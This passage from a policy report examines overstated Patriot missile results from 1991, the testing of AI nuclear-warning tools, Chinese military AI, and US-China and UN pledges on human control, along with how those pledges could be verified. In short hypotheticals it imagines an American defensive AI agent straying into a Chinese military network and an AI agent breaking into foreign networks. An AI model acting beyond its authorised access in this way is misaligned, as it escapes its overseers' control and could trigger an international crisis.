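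In September 1992 the Government Accountability Office (GAO, then called the General Accounting Office), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the Army's high-confidence cases. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reported strong evidence for about 9% and weaker evidence for another 16%. A published summary is unclear about what these are percentages of, since it refers to launches in one sentence and to claimed kills in another. The physicists' counts show that they are percentages of engagements. The Army had high confidence in about 11 kills, of which about 4 had strong evidence, and 4 out of 44 engagements is 9%.

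The 9% is the share of engagements with strong evidence that a warhead was destroyed or disabled, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it. The true success rate could have been higher, and GAO's main conclusion was that the data to determine it did not exist.

### What the Army's evidence consisted of

Patriot units did not routinely record their radar data, apparently because the Army worried that recorders would cause malfunctions. The computer reported a probable kill when a Patriot exploded near the target's predicted position. But the Patriot programme's chief engineer told GAO that the fuse could go off at up to six times the required distance, too far away to do much damage, and the system would still record a kill. His statement is especially credible because it hurt his own programme's case.

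Davis examined the two main documents behind the 70% claim. One was a spreadsheet that an Army office had compiled from telephone calls. In several cases, operators had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched. The officer responsible said he had never meant the spreadsheet as an analysis of performance.

The other was a draft report on damage in Saudi Arabia, based on 24 days of work by one engineer. The engineer reached the sites days or weeks after the attacks, when people had often filled in the craters. The report covered only about a third of the Saudi engagements, although the Army cited it for all of them. In the report, a warhead counted as destroyed by a Patriot unless someone found damage on the ground, and some units had not looked. One photograph of a supposedly disabled warhead showed a fuel tank.

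The Army's defenders reasonably pointed to the limited damage. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, told Congress that more than 30 Scuds had fallen in each of the inhabited areas without causing catastrophic destruction, so something must have been stopping the warheads. This argument carries some weight in a city, where an exploding warhead is hard to miss, but much less in the desert. Some Scuds also failed to explode even though no Patriot had engaged them, and Hildreth cites witnesses who said that some warheads contained only concrete.

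### Measuring misses on television

In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993), MIT researchers Lewis and Postol used news footage that the Army had left out of its assessment. They analysed 33 interception attempts in 18 engagements and found no clear case of a Patriot destroying a warhead.

The cameras recorded 30 frames a second, and a Scud travelled about 70 metres between frames. A Patriot's explosion stays almost still in the air, so it provides a fixed point for measuring the Scud's movement. Lewis and Postol compared the gap between the explosion and the Scud with the distance the Scud appeared to move in one frame. The Patriot could have exploded at any moment between two frames, so the gap might be wrong by up to one frame's movement. This gives a minimum miss distance:

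true miss distance ≥ *d* × (*N* − 1)

Here *d* is the Scud's apparent movement per frame, and *N* is the number of times that movement fits into the gap. In one attempted interception over Riyadh on 26 January 1991, *N* was about nine. If the camera filmed the Scud from the side, *d* was about 70 metres and the Patriot missed by at least 560 metres. If the camera pointed almost along the Scud's path, *d* might shrink to 7 metres, but the minimum miss distance would still be 56 metres. A Patriot had to explode within roughly 5 to 10 metres of a warhead to have a good chance of destroying it.

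GAO, the auditor that had criticised the Army, also examined the work of the Army's critics. In its *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), experts said the footage was unreliable because the frame rate was too low and a single camera could not measure distance. Test ranges use cameras that record 120 to 250 frames a second. GAO accepted these objections, but it relied on interviews with experts and did not do its own technical review of the videos.

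Sullivan and colleagues examined the objections in detail and rejected most of them. The experts were right that the footage could not show exactly how far a Patriot had missed by. But Lewis and Postol only needed to know whether it had missed by much more than 10 metres, and it had in the attempts they classified as clear misses.

A more serious objection was that the bright object in the footage might not be the warhead. The panel answered by comparing fall speeds. From about 11 kilometres up, a warhead would reach the ground in roughly 10 seconds, whereas an empty fuel tank would take 25 to 50. The bright objects fell as fast as a warhead would. In nine engagements where the best footage followed the object all the way down, it showed a flash on the ground. It showed no flash in the one case where the Army had recovered an unexploded warhead.

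The Army's scores for individual Scuds were secret, so the panel could compare only the totals. The Army's 59% success rate meant 26 successes and 18 failures. By then, Lewis and Postol had scored 27 to 29 engagements and counted 26 to 28 of them as failures. The range depended on whether two videos showed Scuds that also appeared in others. With that many failures, the overall success rate could not have exceeded 41%, even if Patriots had succeeded in every engagement missing from the footage.

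The panel checked the method but did not measure the tapes itself, and one of its six members had reservations about identifying the bright object as the warhead. In *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, Robert Stein of Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, and two co-authors replied that the critics' criteria "virtually guarantee" a verdict of failure. That objection is weaker for the engagements in which a warhead seems to have exploded on the ground. Stein and his co-authors also pointed out that the Patriot had since had two major upgrades. The 1991 results are a poor guide to today's Patriot, but the dispute over them still shows how official figures can go wrong.

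### Audits and test reports since 2025

Auditors can do more when records survive. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to intercept the Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran to a software fault. The battery's tracking error grew the longer its computer ran, and after more than 100 hours the system searched for the Scud in the wrong place. Two weeks before the attack, the Army had received Israeli data showing a loss of accuracy. GAO could explain this failure in detail even though nobody could say how often the Patriot had worked.

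Recent audits have focused on the satellites that would supply data to any AI warning software. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) examined the Tracking Layer, a large group of satellites planned for low orbit. It found that the Pentagon was overestimating the readiness of critical parts, including the spacecraft, and was using contractors' schedules to monitor progress. Each batch needs replacing about five years after launch, so delays can leave gaps in coverage. According to Breaking Defense's *SDA must be more realistic about real risks* (2026), the programme is at risk of falling short of both its own goals and its operators' needs.

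Officials can also choose a standard that is easy to meet. The Pentagon said that its first satellites of this kind, together with related communications satellites, qualified as a "minimum viable product". Defense Daily's *Pentagon Says SDA Meeting Minimum Viable Product, But GAO Notes Problems* reports GAO's count for the satellites' laser links. Four contractors had eight standards each, and they met 4 of the 32 in total, three of them by SpaceX. Both statements can be true, because a minimum product need not meet every standard, but a reader who saw only the Pentagon's would get a much more favorable impression of the satellites.

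The *2024 Annual Report* of the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, says that dedicated operational tests alone cannot adequately cover the complexity of AI models. Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, reports that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise to test technologies including AI. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* still lists keeping pace with AI and autonomy as work to be done.

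Missile defence has a related problem because its testers depend heavily on simulations. In *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap*, Sherman (2025) describes the test office's concern about gaps in the models it needs to judge new interceptors. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO also found weaknesses across the department. Pentagon policies did not fully follow good practice, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development, and GAO made 13 recommendations.

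A test office has a reason to say it needs more resources, but GAO's separate criticism makes the warning more believable. These findings concern the Pentagon's ability to test and do not provide an error rate for any AI warning tool. But if testers lack the means to find faults, the absence of reported faults is weak evidence that the software is safe.

### What Chinese sources show

American officials' accounts of Chinese forces are often hard to check because they rest on secret intelligence. For example, General Gebara cited no Chinese document when he told Congress in 2026 that China was moving towards launch on warning. Outside analysts who read Chinese military publications can at least show their evidence, although those publications may be a poor guide to what the military does.

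*Artificial Eyes*, a study by Recorded Future, an American company that sells threat intelligence, examines how the Chinese military uses generative AI for intelligence work, including early warning. It draws on military newspapers, research papers, patent applications, procurement records and contractors' statements. The company concludes that the military is clearly interested in the technology, has designed systems that use it, and has probably bought some. It says it is unclear how widely the military uses these systems or how well they work.

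There is weaker evidence that the military uses AI than that it is interested in AI. In June 2024, military and civilian researchers described an intelligence model they had built from Llama, a language model that Meta had released publicly, which shows that they built a prototype. That December, a state-owned defence institute applied for a patent on a method of training a military model with several kinds of secret and public intelligence, which shows only that the institute proposed the method. The finding that the military probably uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for intelligence relies on a contractor's claim to have supplied one.

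Recorded Future did not check whether the technical claims were true. It warns that developers and sellers of such tools probably have an incentive to exaggerate their effectiveness and play down their faults. Some Chinese military researchers are also cautious. The team that used Llama wrote that existing language models generated too much fabricated information to be suitable for direct use on public intelligence, and another group warned of catastrophic consequences if the models' limits affected command systems.

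Officials and outside analysts may disagree partly because they are answering different questions. A general planning forces for the 2030s has to consider what China might have by then, while an analyst reading procurement records asks what China has bought so far. Planning for a capability without proof that it exists is reasonable, but citing the plan later as proof of the capability is a mistake.

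Exaggerated claims made in one country can also mislead analysts in another. Recorded Future found that Chinese military researchers study American AI programmes to learn from them, and one 2024 article discussed a Pentagon project on intelligence from public sources. If an American vendor overstates what its software can do, Chinese researchers may treat the claim as an accurate description of American capabilities. American analysts could then cite the Chinese papers, such as those in the 2026 New York Times review, as independent evidence that the software works.

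### The report about Baidu

On 12 January 2024 the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its own AI to two commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie and iFlyTek's Spark. Baidu's shares fell 11.5% on the next trading day, a loss of about 36 billion Hong Kong dollars. The newspaper's only source was a paper by military researchers in a Chinese journal.

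Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024), a post in a newsletter about China, compared the South China Morning Post article line by line with the paper it reported on. The paper proposed a design for a military AI that did not yet exist. Its "experiments" consisted of three questions and their answers. The researchers gave Baidu's chatbot Ernie information about an American attack on Libya in 1986 and asked what each side would do. They then gave Spark, another chatbot, a map from the 1991 Gulf War and asked where the armies would go next. The newspaper said military AI had created the map, but Pekingnology found identical maps in public sources.

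The newspaper originally wrote that the laboratory had "forged a physical link" between its AI and the commercial models, but later changed this to say it had "tested" its AI on them. According to Pekingnology, the newspaper did not flag the change until Monday evening, after the shares had fallen.

The paper was also weak evidence that Ernie could predict a battle. The attack took place in 1986, so Ernie may have learned the outcome from its training data. Pekingnology noted that the researchers published only part of the first prompt and set no clear standard for a good answer. The researchers found some of Ernie's answers too general to be very useful.

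The rebuttal argues convincingly against the supposed link, but its subtitle goes too far in claiming "no link with PLA", the Chinese military. The researchers worked at a military university and asked Baidu's chatbot about military operations. Pekingnology concedes that this counts as "use" in the sense that any member of the public can use a chatbot. Disproving one article does not show that the Chinese military avoids commercial models, and Recorded Future's later evidence suggests that it uses them.

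### Incentives and secrecy

An incentive to exaggerate is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it does not show that a claim is false. In February 1991, at a briefing on the defence budget, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said he could not think of "a better argument" for missile defence than the nightly Scud attacks. Hildreth writes that the Patriot's reputation later helped justify budget requests. Cheney may have believed the Patriot was working, and the House committee thought many senior officials did not know the claims of success were false.

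Vendors have an even more direct interest, but they also tend to know the most about their products. The Army's review team had nine officials from the Patriot programme and related offices, plus people from Raytheon. By April 1992 the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for analysis of the missile's performance. Sullivan and colleagues praised the company for adapting the Patriot's software quickly during the war. They argued that the programme office and the manufacturer should never be the only ones to judge a new weapon, though they did not want to exclude such experts.

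Think-tank analysts can depend on material from the companies they assess. At the 1992 hearing, Peter Zimmerman of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, used charts and videotapes that Raytheon had prepared. The physicists were still right to answer his argument about the cameras' frame rate. Similarly, analysts should judge Rhombus Power's claim about Ukraine by the company's record of forecasts rather than its motives.

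Critics gain attention when they find a failure, and they also make mistakes. Lewis and Postol thought that air friction made the falling Scuds glow, but the panel calculated that friction alone could not explain the light. The mistake did not change the miss distances. Outsiders could find the mistake because Lewis and Postol had published their reasoning, while the Army's engagement scores were secret.

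Officials can reply that the best evidence is classified, and sometimes they are right. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence agencies with secret sources warned of an attack that many outside experts thought unlikely. Publishing a warning system's miss rate could also show an adversary how to evade it.

The Patriot case shows why this reply is not enough by itself. GAO and the Congressional Research Service had full access to the Army's classified data, and both concluded that it did not support the Army's claims. In 1994 the American Physical Society offered to study the secret records and the footage together, but the Pentagon replied that another review would add little. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a declassified review published six years after the war, found that many claims about other weapons used in the war, including the F-117 aircraft and the Tomahawk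 missile, were also overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify.

A practical compromise is to let independent reviewers see the secret data and publish their conclusions. Their report may leave out important details, and the public must trust that the reviewers saw everything relevant. The report still gives outsiders more evidence than the claims of the office that bought the system.

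### Questions to ask about a claim

The table applies six questions to General VanHerck's statement in July 2021 that AI could give commanders days of warning of an adversary's moves.

| Question | Answer for VanHerck's claim |
|---|---|
| What exactly does it promise? | Earlier notice of unusual activity, which may or may not precede an attack |
| What is the comparison? | The minutes or hours of notice that commanders were used to |
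| How often did the system succeed, miss something or raise a false alarm? | He gave no figures at the briefing |
| Who ran the test, and who checked it? | His own command ran it; there appears to be no public independent review |
| Were the conditions realistic? | Staffs used shared data in a trial, which does not show how the software would cope with an adversary hiding its preparations |
| What would prove the claim wrong? | A dated list of alerts showing that few came days before a real move, or that most were false |

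Northern Command could make the claim much easier to judge by publishing monthly totals of alerts, false alarms and missed changes, without naming the sites or sensors. If those totals were too sensitive to publish, GAO could examine them in secret and report whether they supported the general's claim.

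## What limits have governments accepted, and can they be verified?

The American, British, French and Chinese governments have promised that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. No treaty makes these promises binding, and none of the four governments has offered to let another check that it is keeping its promise. The promise that the United States and China share covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the software that produces the warning, summarises the intelligence or suggests a response.

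### What governments have put in writing

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made a similar promise that year in a working paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. These are statements of policy, so a new president or prime minister can replace them.

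In December 2024, Congress used the annual defence act for 2025 to make it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear order requires "positive human actions". The section contains no penalty or inspection, and it does not mention the warnings or intelligence that a president would rely on. A 2023 bill, which Congress did not pass, would have barred the government from spending money on a system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. It would have had more force, because officials who spend money that Congress has withheld are breaking the law.

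In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House text quoted by Renshaw and Hunnicutt in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. Later accounts sometimes overstate this. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the British think tank Chatham House, writes that the two presidents agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. But the statement allows AI a large part in the process, because a president who reads an AI-written briefing and then decides is still, at least formally, in control of the decision.

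| Commitment | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French policy, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use | None; each government can change its policy |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| US defence act, December 2024 | Nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out an order | American law, but only a statement of policy |
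| UN resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole | None; the General Assembly can only recommend |
| US–China summit, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | None; a published political commitment |
| US–China talks, November 2026 | "Major military actions", according to an American official | None; no published text |

The Russian government does not appear to have made a comparable public promise.

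### The UN resolution and its opponents

The broadest text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they will do this. It does not call for a ban on AI in these systems.

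The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. The preamble takes note of earlier promises by China, the United States, France and Britain, none of which voted for the resolution.

At the same session, the Assembly voted on a more general resolution about military AI, so the objections to the two resolutions are easy to confuse. The general resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, and the United Nations lists the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The American delegation warned of a path towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use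 of AI* makes clear that this objection was to the general resolution, though the United States also voted against the nuclear one.

The nuclear-armed states probably had further reasons for rejecting resolution 80/23. The Assembly describes human control as a temporary measure until disarmament, and it asks these states to report on some of their most secret equipment. It also demands human control over the whole NC3 system, whereas China and the United States had promised it only for the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could therefore intend to keep its own promise and still reject the resolution.

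States without nuclear weapons continue to press for limits. At a meeting in early December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for those weapons to stay under human control (Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*). The nuclear powers did not attend.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but these lapsed after the change of American president, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. The talks resumed in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington.

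Both sides published the results of that summit. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The AI item mentions neither nuclear weapons nor the armed forces. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

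The White House fact sheet describes the same dialogue and channel in almost the same terms, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). It adds that the two sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, whereas Xinhua's list uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz also points out that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel might cover a chatbot that invents a ship's cargo, or it might cover only an AI agent that breaks into the other country's networks.

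The November talks in Shenzhen produced a bolder claim with less behind it. On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their agreement in a television interview. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes
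- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved

Taken literally, the first version would cover a missile-defence battery that fires automatically at an incoming rocket, while the other two probably would not. All three extend well beyond nuclear weapons, but the commitment is to human "involvement", which is weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed, because an officer who presses a button when prompted by software is still involved.

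Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. In its own account, quoted by the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is compatible with Bessent's description but much vaguer. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but until there is a text, nobody could settle the matter if another official described it differently.

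### What a promise about launch decisions leaves out

Suppose an American president is woken during a standoff with China. Software has combined satellite and radar data to estimate a 92% probability of attack, although the radar alone shows nothing yet. A language model has condensed 40 intelligence reports into one page and left out the one that mentions a planned Chinese missile test. A planning tool offers three responses, all strikes. The president reads the page, picks the smallest strike and gives the order.

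| Step | Biden–Xi statement | American, British and French policy | UN resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software merges the sensor data | Not covered | Covered if the step is "critical" | Covered |
| A language model shortens the intelligence | Not covered | Covered if the step is "critical" | Covered if the intelligence system is part of NC3 |
| A planning tool proposes three strikes | Not covered | Covered if the step is "critical" | Covered |
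| The President gives the order | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The United States would have fully kept its promise to China. It might also have kept the broader promises if an officer had glanced at each result before passing it on, even if the officer had lacked the time or evidence to check it properly.

The SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds broad agreement that people should stay in control but no clear definition of which actions this covers. Some governments may mean that a person must approve each action, and others that a person can watch the system and step in. The meaning of "NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) also varies. In China the term refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the American definition covers everything from monitoring the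 situation to managing the forces. A joint promise about NC3 could therefore apply to quite different equipment in each country.

More precise wording would help. A government could promise, for example, that its leader will always see the satellite and radar readings separately, and that every list of options will include waiting. This would address Kimball's worry, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), that commanders will receive algorithm-written menus that leave out more creative solutions. Neither promise would reveal much about the sensors.

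### Why software limits are hard to verify

Arms control has usually limited objects that inspectors can count. Under New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026, inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count its warheads. Missiles also take months to build and are difficult to hide from satellites. Limits on software are harder to verify because a program can be copied in seconds, and two computers that look identical may be running very different software.

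If American inspectors examined a Chinese warning computer and found no forbidden AI, Chinese engineers could still install it the next day. A cryptographic fingerprint would partly solve this problem. It is a short code calculated from a program, and any change to the program changes the code. Inspectors could record the fingerprint on one visit and compare it on the next. If the two matched, and the inspectors could trust the equipment that calculated them, they would know that the program on that computer was the same on both days. They still couldn't tell what the computer had run between visits, or what was running in another building.

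The number of systems also makes verification harder. If a state hid a forbidden program in one of 150 systems, roughly the number in the American network, and inspectors examined 15 at random, they would have a 10% chance of finding it. They would have no chance of finding a program on a system the state had not declared.

The limit may also apply to how people use the software. The same language model could summarise reports for a general who also reads the originals or for one who never does, so an inspector would have to watch the staff at work. Officers who know they are being watched will presumably be careful. Records of how long each officer took to approve a result would be better evidence, but they would show a rival how quickly the command system reacts.

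Secrecy is the largest obstacle to verification. To confirm that a warning program works as promised, inspectors would want its code, its error rates and some of its data. The inspectors' government could use that information to learn how to hide a missile from the program or make it report one that is not there. The government that owns the program would therefore have good reason to refuse inspection, even if the program worked as promised.

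Physical limits are easier to check. If a launch order must pass through a hand-operated switch, an inspector can check that no data cable bypasses it. This works for the last step before launch, where governments already agree on limits, but hardly at all for warnings and briefings.

An unverified promise can still be useful if each side has its own reasons to keep it. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, a participant in US–China discussions on AI, says the discussions rest on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Neither Trump nor Xi gains much from letting a computer start a nuclear war, so the promise about launch decisions needs little enforcement. Messmer proposes extending it to every nuclear-armed state, through separate national statements if a joint one is too difficult. That would be easy for states to accept but would have little effect, because they are more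 tempted to use AI in warning and planning, where cheating might give them an advantage.

### Firebreaks and testing standards

Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. His article does not describe a design. One possible design would stop any AI output from reaching the systems that transmit launch orders. Another, for conventional war, would prevent targeting software from proposing strikes on a list of nuclear command posts and warning radars unless a senior officer overrode the block.

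The second version deals with a more likely danger, but it depends on the list. China would have to tell the United States which of its command posts control nuclear weapons, or rely on American guesses. It might also be tempted to move conventional headquarters into the protected buildings. As a precedent, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them, but those lists do not have to include military command posts, which are more sensitive. A firebreak adopted only by the United States, using its own intelligence, would still prevent some accidental attacks without requiring an exchange.

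Each country can also adopt testing standards without waiting for a rival. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable of more than 60 specialists held that February. One of its policy options is a testing regime specifically for AI in nuclear-related systems, covering reliability, deliberate attacks on the software, and how well people and AI perform together. Testing them together matters because an officer and a model that each perform well alone may still perform badly as a team.

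Such tests would be expensive. By the rule of thumb used for missile tracks, a developer would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure to show that a program fails less than once in 10,000 cases, and might have to repeat many of them after each update. Participants also said that policymakers often do not understand current models well enough to write precise rules, while developers know too little about nuclear operations to predict how their models might behave there. A standard written by either group alone could easily require the wrong tests.

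Kimball proposes adding independent audits and regular reports by military officials on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations. Audits by a country's own security-cleared inspectors avoid most of the secrecy problem, but they would reassure that country's legislators much more than its rivals, who would have to trust the auditors.

### Reporting incidents and talking in a crisis

The incident channel announced in September 2026 could help if an AI system did something its owners had not intended. A Tsinghua University scholar cited by the newsletter aisafetychina warns that one side could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack, and recommends a way to communicate about such incidents. If an American defensive agent strayed into a Chinese military network, Washington could report the mistake, say what the agent had done and offer to help remove it.

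The Chinese government would have to decide whether to believe this, because a state caught spying would also say that its software had malfunctioned. The message would be more convincing if it came before China discovered the intrusion and included technical details that China could check. Those details might expose American methods, so American officials would have to decide within hours whether to share them to reduce the risk of a misunderstanding.

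Routine reports about smaller incidents could build some credibility beforehand. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see a benefit.

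The maritime talks are a mixed precedent, however. China cancelled a round in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and the two militaries did not hold another until April 2024. In February 2023, on the day American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. A hotline costs little to install, but a government may refuse to answer it during a crisis to show its anger. An agreement to keep the AI channel open even when other military contacts stop would probably be worth more than better equipment.

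A message must also reach the right people. Norway gave notice of its 1995 rocket launch, but the Russian radar crews never received it.

### Sharing warning data

Around New Year 2000, when many people feared computer failures, Russian and American officers monitored missile-warning data together at a base in Colorado. In June 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow for exchanging data from their warning systems. The centre never opened, partly because of disputes over taxes and legal liability.

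A modern centre could let each side check a doubtful alarm against data from the other side's separately built sensors and software. If American satellite software mistook sunlight for a missile, Russian data might show no launch. But Russia would also report no launch if it were attacking, so its data would be least reassuring about a Russian attack, which is what the United States fears most. The shared data would be more useful if a third country launched a missile, because neither side would have a reason to hide it.

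Sharing early-warning data would reveal what each side's satellites could detect and how quickly. Governments could reveal less by delaying the data or making them less precise, but a delay of even ten minutes would make them useless in a missile alert. Governments can instead give advance notice of test launches, which reveals nothing about their sensors. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. In the example of the misled president, a notice sent directly from China to the warning centre would have supplied the fact that the language model left out.

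### Allowing more time before a launch

Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A US president could order STRATCOM to stop planning to launch before warheads land, or to require radar confirmation before presenting any option to fire. This would reduce the danger from faulty AI warnings even if no one inspected the AI, because a false alarm would usually become obvious once no warheads arrived.

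The change would cost little money, but in a real attack, a president who waited could lose nearly all of the country's roughly 400 silo-based missiles. The United States could still retaliate from submarines, but it would give up whatever deterrence the option of launching early provides.

A new launch plan is as hard to verify as software, since it exists on paper and in officers' training. Physical measures are easier to observe. If a state stored its warheads several hours' drive from its missiles, inspectors could check the storage sites, and satellites might detect the trucks if the state began returning the warheads. But a rival that saw the trucks might interpret the movement as preparation for an attack.

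One panellist at the February roundtable argued that delaying a response to possible nuclear escalation can itself calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels takes time. The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy instead favours speed.

### Could limits make warning worse?

The main objection to all these limits is that they might deprive a state of better warning. Even Messmer, who supports restricting AI in launch decisions, thinks AI in early warning could give leaders more time. A ban on AI in NC3 would presumably have ruled out the Space Force's filter for missile tracks, which removed 80% of the false ones in a trial.

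Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, calls a complete ban unrealistic and suggests that China and the United States weigh the benefits while looking for red lines that both can accept. Participants in the Washington roundtable similarly said that AI was already in parts of NC3 and that arguing for or against it as a whole was not useful. The policy options drawn from their discussion prioritise maintenance, limited monitoring and finding cyber weaknesses, while guarding against "function creep", in which a tool approved for one job is gradually used for a more sensitive one.

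The objection is therefore strong against a general ban but much weaker against limits on particular functions. A rule that software may rank missile tracks but not delete them would keep most of the benefit of the Space Force's filter, because officers could look at the most likely tracks first and still find the rest. Requiring separate satellite and radar displays might delay an officer by a few seconds, but neither rule would prevent a government from using the best detector it could build.

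The case is harder when a limit does slow a state down and its rival ignores it. Su and colleagues note that fear of missing a fast or stealthy attack may push governments to adopt AI sooner and more widely. A Chinese general with that fear would see a rule requiring human review of every alert as a risk to the whole arsenal, especially if nobody could verify that the Americans followed it too. Making China's missiles harder to destroy might help more than a better inspection scheme.
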